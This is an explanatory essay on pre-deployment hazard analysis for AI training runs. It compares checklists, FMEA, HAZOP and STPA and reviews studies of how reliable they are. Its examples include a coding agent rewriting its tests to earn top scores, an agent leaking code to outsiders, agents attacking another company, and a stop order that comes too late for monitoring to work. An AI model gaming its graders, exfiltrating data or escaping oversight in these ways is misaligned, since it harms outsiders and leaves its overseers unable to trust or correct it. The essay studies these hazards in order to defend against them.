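# Written standards or expert judgement: hazard analysis before AI systems are trained and deployed

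## Hazard analysis before deployment and the two ways of doing it

Hazard analysis means working out, before an activity starts, what could go wrong, how each problem could cause harm, and which safeguards are needed. Nuclear sites and laboratories in the United States do it before maintenance jobs and equipment upgrades. AI developers face the same task before they train, test or release a model.

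A developer can analyse hazards before deployment in two ways. It can write down in advance what people must check, how they must check it or what result is acceptable, and hold every project to that document. Or it can ask qualified people to review the plan and rely on what they notice. Nearly every organisation does some of both, and the disagreement is over how much of each.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI developers should assess risks. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put 50 statements about good practice to experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who answered, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment, and nobody disagreed. The researchers chose the respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the figure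 reflects opinion within that field. It also doesn't show how developers should do the assessment.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. The *Work Planning and Control Standard* (2026) of Sanford Lab, an underground physics laboratory in South Dakota, similarly defines it as "a condition, event or circumstance" that could lead or contribute to an undesirable event. High voltage is a hazard, and so is an AI agent that sends confidential code to outsiders. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) includes the latter among the 18 hazards it uses to study a coding assistant inside an AI company.

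Mylius prefers a definition from systems engineering, in which a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. The difference matters more for AI than for electricity. A live wire is dangerous in any building, while a language model may be harmless with no tools but dangerous with a network connection and no one watching. An analyst who looks for hazards only in the model will miss the ones that come from its access and surroundings.

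*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards measure risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, whereas general management standards count any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. This section uses the safety meaning, in which risk adds likelihood and severity to a hazard. A team can list a hazard without knowing how likely it is to cause harm, which is useful because AI developers seldom have figures for that likelihood.

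A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects or limits a harm, such as isolation from the internet or a monitor that can stop a run. International standards use the word "control", but AI researchers also use "AI control" for a particular research programme on containing models that may be working against their developers, so "safeguard" is less ambiguous. Developers usually combine several safeguards because they assume some will fail. This assumption is sound, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

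Hazard identification means listing the hazards before an activity starts. Hazard analysis also includes working out how each hazard could cause harm and choosing safeguards. Work planning is broader and covers defining a job, analysing its hazards, setting its safeguards and authorising it. In *Streamlining Activity-Level Hazard Analysis* (2003), the US Department of Energy advised its sites to build hazard analysis into work planning so that nobody treats it as separate paperwork. "Activity level" means a single job rather than the whole site.

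The department also described screening, a short first check to decide how much analysis a job needs. At Sanford Lab, for example, people may analyze low-risk work informally, even by word of mouth. They must document the analysis for high-risk work, either on a form for that job or, if the work is routine, in a standing procedure.

For an AI company, the activity to be analysed is a single training run, experiment or evaluation. Most leading developers have published a company safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks cover models in general, so an engineer who wants to know whether a particular run may start still needs someone to analyse it.

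### Where the question arises in AI development

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection of examples. The model takes no actions at this stage. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it according to a score. If the tasks involve tools, the model already runs programs and sends commands during training. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Internal use, when employees give the model real work, comes next, followed by public release.

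These stages overlap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three company policies by an organisation that tests AI models, found that companies typically scheduled evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" broadly, to cover any release to certain users and any application to real-world tasks, including a company's use of its own model.

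For a long time the main checkpoint came near the end of this sequence. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reached the "High" capability threshold before deploying it. It required safeguards during development only at the next threshold, "Critical". The checkpoint moved earlier after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

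By November OpenAI had divided the work into three stages, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes: research in closed environments, internal deployment and external deployment. Each model has a safety review before it may move to the next stage. During training the company cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it uses isolation and monitoring. As it gives people wider access, it has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour.

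### Three kinds of written standard

Some written standards prescribe a safeguard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the company has required stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model. For models at least as capable as its model Sol, it has also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools. An inspector can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer has complied with such a standard. But a prescribed safeguard helps against the hazards its writers had in mind, and may not help against any others.

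Others prescribe a method and leave the safeguards open. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Ziosi and colleagues summarise, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to a design's parameters and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The international standard IEC 31010 catalogues this and many other techniques. An inspector can confirm that the team went through every guideword, but it is much harder to confirm that the team's answers were good.

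A goal-setting standard specifies the acceptable result and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Goals like these are usable only if someone can estimate the probability.

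AI companies mostly cannot do this, and they use capability thresholds instead. Once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards become compulsory. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out circumstances such as who might want to misuse the model and what obstacles they would face.

A document's kind does not determine whether it is binding. DOE's *Activity-Level Work Planning and Control Implementation* (2014) is a handbook of optional approaches for meeting the department's requirements at its nuclear facilities. The sites must meet the requirements but may use other approaches.

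### Three kinds of judgement

Judgement also varies in how much training and procedure support it. Unaided judgement is what people think could go wrong when they have neither a procedure nor relevant training. Trained judgement is a decision by qualified people who draw on experience and are free to adapt their analysis to the problem. In structured judgement, an organiser collects and combines expert opinions by a fixed procedure. For example, the organiser may first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to the opinions of those who did well.

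It is not always clear which of these a company is using. Mylius read the 2025 safety frameworks of several leading developers and found references to expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no description of a systematic method for finding hazards. Such a workshop may draw on highly trained judgement. It may also gather excellent biologists and security engineers who have never done a hazard analysis, in which case their judgement on this task is close to unaided.

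### Most systems mix the two

HAZOP, the textbook example of a written approach, relies heavily on the judgement of the team of experts who apply it. Company frameworks combine written standards and judgement in a different way. OpenAI has written capability thresholds, and a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

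Asking which steps an organisation has fixed in writing, and who may depart from them, is more useful than asking whether it follows rules or experts. An organisation might fix the screening questions and who has to sign, but leave the search for hazards to specialists. Who can waive a rule matters as much as its wording. An isolation rule is weak if an engineer with a deadline can waive it alone, but much stronger if only a safety committee can waive it and must record its reasons.

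### Completeness and agreement

Completeness and agreement between analysts are two measures for comparing the approaches. Completeness is the share of real hazards that an analysis finds. Agreement is the extent to which separate people or teams find the same hazards and rate them similarly.

Suppose a planned job has 20 real hazards and two teams analyse it separately. Each finds 12, so each analysis is 60% complete. If only six hazards appear on both lists, the teams have found 18 different hazards and agree on a third of them. Repeatability looks poor, but the combined list is 90% complete. If both teams instead use the same checklist and find the same 12 hazards, they agree completely, but the combined list is only 60% complete. A written method can therefore raise agreement without finding more hazards, so agreement and completeness each need their own evidence.

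Completeness is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the hazards. Researchers have to build a reference list, for instance from everything that any team found or from accidents that happened later. For AI, both sources are limited. Ziosi and colleagues point out that incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted attention, and that past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. They also relay a warning that published catalogues of AI risks may seem more complete than they are.

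### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as "this agent can work on our code without leaking it", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A test result might support a claim about a monitor, and a network diagram might support a claim about isolation. Reviewers can then challenge the argument wherever it looks weakest.

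*Safety cases for frontier AI* applies safety cases to decisions to develop a model as well as decisions to deploy it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case also depends on its hazard analysis. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, the argument will contain no claim about it, and a reviewer who checks only the claims will not notice the omission.

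### One example run

The following imagined training run combines practices that OpenAI has adopted or recommended. A developer wants to turn a pretrained model that writes passable code into a coding agent, a system that carries out software tasks by itself. The training material is a large set of tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program so that it passes a set of tests.

For each attempt, the developer's software opens a sandbox, a sealed workspace on a virtual machine that separates the work from the physical computer. Inside it, the model can use tools to read and edit files, enter commands and run the programs it has written. A barrier around the whole computing cluster blocks access to the live internet. Because programmers constantly need outside code and documentation, the sandboxes can request copies from an internal cache.

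The model enters a command, the sandbox executes it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. When the attempt ends, an automated grader scores the result, largely by running the tests. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make actions like those that led to high scores more likely, and a new batch of attempts begins. This goes on for weeks, and by the last week the model differs from the one in the first week and is probably more capable.

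Several parts of the set-up follow the guidelines reported in The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (September 2026). People and AI agents have checked the tasks for flaws. A transcript of every attempt goes into storage, where nobody can alter it. A live monitor checks for misconduct, and its alert system can call an engineer on duty and pause the run automatically. The research team wants to start on Monday, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it.

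### The main argument for each side

The case for written standards is that other people can check them and that the result doesn't depend on who is on duty. If the rule is that code written by a model runs only in an isolated sandbox, an auditor can inspect the sandbox without trusting the research team's opinion of its own project. Mylius goes further and calls it impossible to have high assurance in a safety case without a systematic method of finding hazards, because nobody could be confident that the analysts had missed nothing important. He is right that an unrecorded discussion gives an outsider very little to check. But a systematic record proves only that the team took every step, and the team could still have missed a hazard.

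The case for experts is that they can notice hazards that no rule covers, which matters more in a young field. Ziosi and colleagues observe that existing AI risk standards largely predate today's general-purpose models, and that many safeguards have little or no record of use in real conditions. People writing rules for AI have had less experience to draw on than those writing rules for aviation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access. This is good evidence that the written tests were incomplete, but weaker evidence for expert foresight, since the failures came to light only once the model was in use. OpenAI then used what people had noticed to add new evaluations to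 its written tests.

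## Written methods of hazard analysis, step by step

A written method sets the questions that analysts must ask and leaves the answers to them. Four common methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. A checklist starts from past problems, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from the parts of a system, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the way the design should work, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the people and programs that control the system. The starting point strongly affects which hazards analysts find, even for something as small as a research team's coding-agent run.

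### Checklists

To use a checklist, an analyst needs a description of the planned work and a list of questions, most of which come from earlier accidents, near misses or rules. The analyst answers each question, attaches evidence where it matters, and lists the gaps that someone must close before the work starts.

For the coding-agent run, the questions might include whether a program in the sandbox can open a connection to the internet, whether any of the tasks contain real passwords, whether anyone has tested the automatic pause since the last software update, and who is on duty on Saturday night. An engineer who joined last month could get through the list in an hour or two, and an auditor could repeat the exercise later. A checklist is therefore quick enough to use for every small experiment, which the other methods generally are not.

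Much of the skill in writing a checklist goes into wording the questions. Anyone who believes the sandbox is isolated will answer yes to "Is the sandbox isolated?", whereas "When did someone last try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and what happened?" requires a date and a result. Only someone who knows how isolation tends to fail will think to ask the second question. A checklist therefore contains expert judgement, but that judgement was made months or years earlier, about other projects. Many lists end with a question about "any other hazards", which the analyst has to answer without a method.

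Checklists are also useful for reviewing the results of other methods. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) provides one for lists of hazards. The reviewer checks, among other things, that no hazard names an individual component and that none contains the word "unsafe", since "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify which state to prevent.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

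FMEA is a bottom-up method. In *Failure Mode Effects Analysis* (2005), the Indian national standard, the analyst starts from how basic elements can fail and how the system is structured, then determines how each failure affects the whole system.

A team first chooses a topic, usually a high-risk process, and brings in members from several disciplines. It draws the process as a flowchart and identifies possible failures, with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article in a health-services journal, teams usually score on ten-point scales with a written description for each number. PTC's *The FMEA Process*, a software company's manual, adds that the analyst should begin at the lowest level and record the worst effect of each failure on the item itself, the system and the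 mission.

A high detection score means that people would probably miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

With ten-point scales it runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. An FMEA of the coding-agent run might contain these rows, with illustrative scores:

| Part and failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
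|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet barrier: a configuration change opens a route to the outside | The model's commands reach other organisations' computers | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Automated grader: crashes without returning a score | The developer wastes computing time and repeats the attempts | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| Live monitor: stops receiving some transcripts | Misconduct goes unnoticed until someone reads the stored copies | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |

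The monitor is rightly ranked first. But the barrier and the grader tie at 54, although an open barrier could harm strangers and a crashed grader only wastes some of the developer's computing time. If the company acts only on numbers above 100, it will address neither.

Ties like this are common. Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations of scores but only 120 different products, and 15 combinations give 54. A one-point disagreement also changes the priority number proportionally more when the score is low, so the team's arguments about low scores will move the ranking much further than its arguments about high ones. If one analyst gives the barrier 3 for occurrence instead of 2, its priority number rises by half, from 54 to 81. If another gives it 10 for severity instead of 9, the number rises only to 60.

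The underlying problem is that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than an 8, but not necessarily three times as bad as a 3. An attack on another company may be thousands of times worse than a lost hour of computing, but if they score 9 and 3, multiplication makes the attack count as only three times worse, and a low probability can then cancel the difference. The car industry has dropped the formula for similar reasons. According to Reliamag's trade guide *How to Perform FMEA*, the industry's joint AIAG-VDA handbook of 2019 replaced the priority number with Action Priority tables, in which the team looks up a combination of scores instead of multiplying them. A table can make every severity of 9 urgent, which fixes the tie, but the result still depends on the scores the team enters.

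Choosing those scores takes judgement. According to TWI's *What is failure mode and effects analysis fmea*, the values are specific to each business, so a 7 at one AI developer may not match a 7 at another. A manufacturer can base an occurrence score on how often a valve has failed, but a developer starting a new kind of training run has no such record, so its score is close to a guess.

A more serious difficulty for AI is deciding what to count as a failure. Suppose the model gets a top score by rewriting the tests. The sandbox ran the commands, the grader ran the tests, and the training software adjusted the model according to the score, so every part worked. An alert analyst could still add "grader accepts altered tests" as a failure mode, but working through the parts list won't lead them to it. Treating the model as another part hardly helps, because "model behaves badly" is true of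 almost every hazard worth listing. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using FMEA to analyse a coding agent because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to hazards that arise between them.

### Hazard and operability studies

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for process plants. The team needs a fairly complete design, divided into sections, with a statement of the design intent for each section, such as "cooling water flows to the reactor at this rate". A leader combines guide words with each section's parameters, so that "no" and "flow" make "no flow". The team considers the causes and consequences of this deviation, which safeguards already exist, and whether they are enough. A secretary records the answers, and the leader moves to the next combination.

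The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Teams often add "early", "late", "before" and "after" when timing or sequence matters. The study produces a worksheet that lists each deviation with its causes, consequences, safeguards and any required action.

The internal cache in the coding-agent run suits this treatment. The intent is that requested files move from the cache into the sandbox. With "no", the files don't arrive, and the model fails tasks it could have solved. With "other than", the wrong file arrives, perhaps one that an outsider has tampered with. With "reverse", data moves from the sandbox into the cache. If the cache accepts it, programs in other sandboxes can read it, and attempts that should be separate can exchange files. People who think of the cache only as a source of files could easily overlook this until the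 leader says "reverse".

The team uses the guide words to generate deviations, then decides which are credible. Some combinations make no sense, but others that sound absurd turn out to be something a team member has seen happen. A leader who hurries past the odd ones to save time may miss the study's most valuable finding. Dividing the design into sections also takes skill, because the team can miss deviations if the sections are very large and can spend weeks on the study if they are very small.

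Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP partly because it assumes a process with well-defined parts and a clear design intent, and makes no allowance for an adversary. The objection about design intent is right for the model's own conduct, since nobody has written down what its next command should be. It is weaker for the equipment around the model. The cache, the barrier and the transcript store all have an intended behaviour, and guide words can expose deviations from it.

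More broadly, Leveson and Thomas object that HAZOP is another method that traces chains of events, using a deviation as the event where other methods use a failure. An analyst who looks for departures from the specification assumes that the specification is safe, which isn't always true.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to cover accidents in which nothing breaks. The handbook describes one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which more reliable components would not have prevented. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected these sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The developers had also set the software to start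 running earlier than planned, to even out the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA treats an accident like this as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on its picture of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The lander's software had a wrong process model, in which the spacecraft was already on the ground. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that in systems that contain AI, the state of the system or its surroundings can also make a control action unsafe even when every component in the loop operates properly.

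**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree with the people who have a stake in the system on the losses they want to prevent. For the coding-agent run these might be harm to other organisations, a leak of confidential code and a trained model that is unfit for use. They then list the hazards, as states of the whole system. A hazard must be something the designers can influence, and it must not be part of the system's normal work. "The model executes code" could lead to a loss, but executing code is the purpose of the run. "The barrier fails" is a cause and belongs to a later step. Two proper hazards would be:

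- H1: the run exchanges data with computers outside the cluster.
- H2: the run strengthens behaviour that the developer has forbidden.

Analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, so H1 becomes "the run must not exchange data with computers outside the cluster". Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because it is hard to see what is missing from a long list. Mylius used 18 hazards for his coding assistant and Carlucci and colleagues used eight for theirs, so analysts of fairly similar systems can choose quite different levels of detail.

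Next the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what. In the coding-agent run, the research team starts the run and sets its tasks. The training software adjusts the model, the model sends commands to the sandbox, and the engineer on duty can pause everything. Scores, transcripts and alerts travel back as feedback. The analysts start with a very general diagram and add detail as they need it. A missing arrow can be a finding, for instance if the engineer on duty can pause the run but receives no information about what the model is doing.

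**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action in turn and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

- the controller does not provide it;
- the controller provides it when it should not;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

At this point the analysts ignore existing safeguards and don't ask how likely anything is.

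**Loss scenarios.** Finally they work out how each unsafe control action could come about. Carlucci and colleagues follow a scheme of John Thomas's with four classes. The controller may decide badly despite accurate feedback, or decide badly because the feedback is wrong or late. It may also issue the right command which never takes effect, or the command may arrive and the process may not respond as expected. For the coding-agent run, the last two steps might produce these rows:

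| Control action | When it is unsafe | Hazard | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty pauses the run | The pause comes after the model's commands have reached outside computers | H1 | The alert waits in a queue behind routine ones |
| The training software adjusts the model | The adjustment rewards an attempt that earned its score by altering the tests | H2 | The grader runs whatever test files it finds in the sandbox, as its design specifies |
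| The research team restarts a paused run | The restart comes before anyone knows why the run paused | H1, H2 | The team has a deadline and needs nobody else's consent |

The analyst asked when an adjustment would be harmful instead of what might break, so the table now has a row for the altered tests, which an FMEA could easily miss. A list of equipment would also be unlikely to suggest the restart hazard. Each scenario leads to a requirement. The grader must restore the original test files before it runs them, and someone outside the research team must agree to a restart.

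### Adapting STPA to learned behaviour

STPA works best when the analyst can describe how a controller decides. Nobody can describe a neural network's decisions the way an engineer can describe a thermostat's, and checking every action in every possible situation would take far too much computing. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for systems trained by reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a simulated delivery drone.

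They keep STPA's first step and change the later ones. The analysts divide the task into phases, which for the drone were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The drone's controller learns the whole mission at once, over 20 million time steps, but the analysts test it on each phase separately. To find loss scenarios, they vary conditions such as sensor noise, slow motors and wind, and see which combinations cause problems. If landings go wrong in strong wind, the developers might add more wind to the training or penalise hard touchdowns, then analyse the new controller again. Experiments thus replace much of the reasoning from a diagram. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that the method gives no formal guarantees and that people still have to interpret the results.

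Some of this should carry over to a language model. A coding attempt also has phases, such as reading the task, editing files and running tests, and it makes sense to analyse any system again after changing its training. The systematic variation is harder to transfer, because testers can raise wind speed in steps but possible commands and instructions have no comparable scale. The drone also had precise limits to violate, such as a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from obstacles, while few forbidden behaviours of a coding agent are so easy to measure.

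### Trials on AI coding agents

Mylius proposed ordinary STPA to fill the gap he had found in company safety frameworks, and tried it on an AI company's internal research assistant. He listed six losses, then focused on the loss of intellectual property and on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He chose four of the many unsafe control actions to develop into scenarios.

In one of them, staff discover that the agent is leaking code but put off shutting it down because an important project would suffer. Mylius traces the delay to conflicting goals, managers who underestimate the damage, and security staff who lack the authority to insist. No test of the model would have revealed this. A good workshop might have, and Mylius says that other systematic methods could reach similar results. He compared his findings with an existing sketch of a safety case, which was never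 meant to be exhaustive. The comparison is therefore a reason to try STPA, but it doesn't measure how much more STPA finds.

Mylius proposes a pilot for companies that have no structured method. One or two people would choose a single threat and learn STPA, which would take a few weeks if they already work in system safety. They would then interview the engineers who know the set-up and draw the control structure. Their colleagues would compare the resulting scenarios with the hazards the company already knew about, and the company would track the cost. In support, Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot cost little, though the estimate was made in hindsight and deserves some caution.

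He also thinks STPA could help build safety cases. Its losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios would supply the successive levels of claims, so when the system changes, the developer could trace which claims the change affects.

Carlucci and colleagues went further in June 2026 and applied three methods to one case, a coding agent with access to its developer's own code. They modelled a generic developer reconstructed from company documents, laws and research, so their findings don't show what happens inside any company. They had considered estimating probabilities instead, but there is no established way to break a loss of control over AI into steps that an analyst could quantify, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate.

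Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is related to STPA and is used for projects that exist only as a description. Analysts start with a document that sets out who in an organisation will be in charge of what, what they may do and what information they will receive. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. They recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The source documents described technical safeguards in some detail but often didn't specify who decided the policy behind them. They also named an official who could authorise wider use of a model before a full audit but nobody who could restrict its use, although such an official may well exist without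 being mentioned publicly.

For the STPA, the researchers defined three controllers with seven control actions between them. These led to 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios. In one important group of scenarios, again without any component failing, a correct order to stop the agent comes too late to have any effect. Either the organisation's own procedure takes too long or the relevant information is slow to reach the person who has to act.

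The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how a sound arrangement might degrade through ordinary use. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Where one function's output feeds another, variation can pass between them. The analyst then considers what would happen if the performance of several functions was barely acceptable on the same day.

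This produced four patterns:

- Staff relax several safeguards over the months, each for a sensible reason, and because the same pressures act on all of them they weaken together.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the safeguards still suit the old one.
- Code from the agent gradually fills the codebase, including the tests that people use to judge the agent's later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code and see what it has led them to expect.

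Carlucci and colleagues also dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was just ordinary software quality management.

FRAM fitted the case least well. Analysts using it are meant to observe how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how people should work. The method assumes that technical functions vary little, which is untrue of AI agents, so the researchers had to override that assumption. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the analysis would not apply if a model were deliberately working against its developer.

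The three methods found different things, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend using them in sequence, with STECA first and FRAM last. This recommendation is plausible, but they have not tried it because they ran all three in parallel. They call their results illustrative, and nobody has yet checked the hazards against a developer's internal records to see whether they are real.

### Boundaries and stopping points

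Before using any of these methods, analysts have to decide what the system includes. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, that covers the release of radioactive material but not the wind. The choice is less clear for a training run. The developer doesn't employ the contractors who write its coding tasks, but it can choose them and check their work. It may rent its computers from another company whose staff can change the network. A team that leaves out either group will not find the hazards that group creates.

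Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer and defined losses from the developer's point of view. Their list covers intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing and control over the company's own systems, but not injury to outsiders. They treat such harm as a loss to society, a stakeholder at a higher level, and accept that this appears to understate the stakes. A regulator using the same method would probably start with deaths and injuries and identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to differ in any case, and say that the methods make judgements open to audit but don't remove them.

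Both trials also left out training. Mylius excluded everything before deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues studied a model already in use inside the company. Anyone who uses STPA to decide whether to start a training run can follow the same procedure, but will have to draw a new control structure that includes the grader and the training software.

The methods give little guidance on when to stop. Under PTC's manual, analysts repeat an FMEA until every failure mode poses an acceptable risk, and whoever authorises the analysis must define "acceptable". If the research team settles that definition on Friday afternoon, with the computers booked for Monday, the deadline is likely to influence it.

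STPA can take even longer, because each box in the control structure can be broken down into more controllers. Mylius suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most, though the team must still draw the whole structure. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate their 250 scenarios. They report that the scenarios were independently verified but far too detailed for such a simple system, and they used a second copy of the model to sort them into 35 general types. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. They also chose not to rank their hazards, because scores without operating data would have looked more reliable than they were.

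Opinions differ on how much skill STPA requires. Mylius thinks that a few weeks of training or self-study are enough for someone who already works in system safety. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) ask for a team from several disciplines under a qualified facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience leading large STPA projects. They say that success is limited without training, practice and such a person. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, so he knows the method very well and also has reason to value experts in it. A newcomer can probably fill in the tables after a few weeks, but noticing that a controller is missing from the diagram is harder. A company that makes STPA compulsory for its training runs will still have to decide who is competent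 to lead the analysis.

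## How complete and repeatable written methods are

Researchers have tested the agreement and completeness of written methods mainly in hospitals, chemical plants and construction.

### Two hospital teams, one process

In 2009 Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber asked two teams at hospitals in the same English trust to run separate FMEAs on one process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had members from several professions and listed about 50 failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists, a fifth of the about 83 different failures the teams found.

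The two teams agreed little better on causes and remedies. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that one team named 21 causes and the other 32, with ten in common. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, of which nine matched. Their priority numbers totalled 1,165 and 4,518, averaging roughly 23 and 90 per failure. They also disagreed about which five failures were the worst, so a hospital with money to fix only five would have chosen a different set depending on which team it asked.

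Shebl's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, concluded that teams could map a process reliably but could not reliably identify or score its failures. This is plausible because staff can watch a process but have to imagine most of the ways it might fail. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) advised against using FMEA to rank failures but thought the mapping was valuable. With only one pair of teams, however, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the method and how much from the people or their hospitals.

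A later pair of teams agreed much better. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) divided 13 pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital into two teams to analyse how the pharmacy dispenses medicines to outpatients. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and the researchers matched 69 of these 90 entries to entries on the other list. The researchers then condensed the matches into 24 shared failures, which would make the overlap about half.

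These two teams often scored the same failure very differently. For copying the wrong dose onto a label, one team gave a score of 36 and the other gave 6, on a scale that ran up to 100. They differed even though everyone was a pharmacist, both teams had a similar mix of seniority, and one researcher facilitated every meeting. They could easily have shared blind spots too, as no doctor, nurse or patient took part.

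### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Chemical safety specialists have run larger comparisons. Eleven European teams took part in a benchmark exercise on major chemical hazards between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that the teams' final results differed greatly and that the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. A second exercise, from 1998 to 2001, was meant to find those reasons.

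*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven experienced teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline and facilities for ships and trucks. The teams used many different methods, including HAZOP and checklists. All seven found the most important accidents, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to find the largest hazards, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn against applying the result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to find hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

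The teams agreed far less on how often accidents would happen. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Much of this gap came from different assumptions about the pipe rather than from differences in expertise. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. When the organisers fixed these inputs and asked for new estimates, the highest was only about six times the lowest.

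Common inputs didn't always help. For a truck disconnecting from its unloading arm, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had split this event into four causes, found failure data for only one and guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. For a truck's tank bursting, the range widened because one team's estimate rose several hundredfold.

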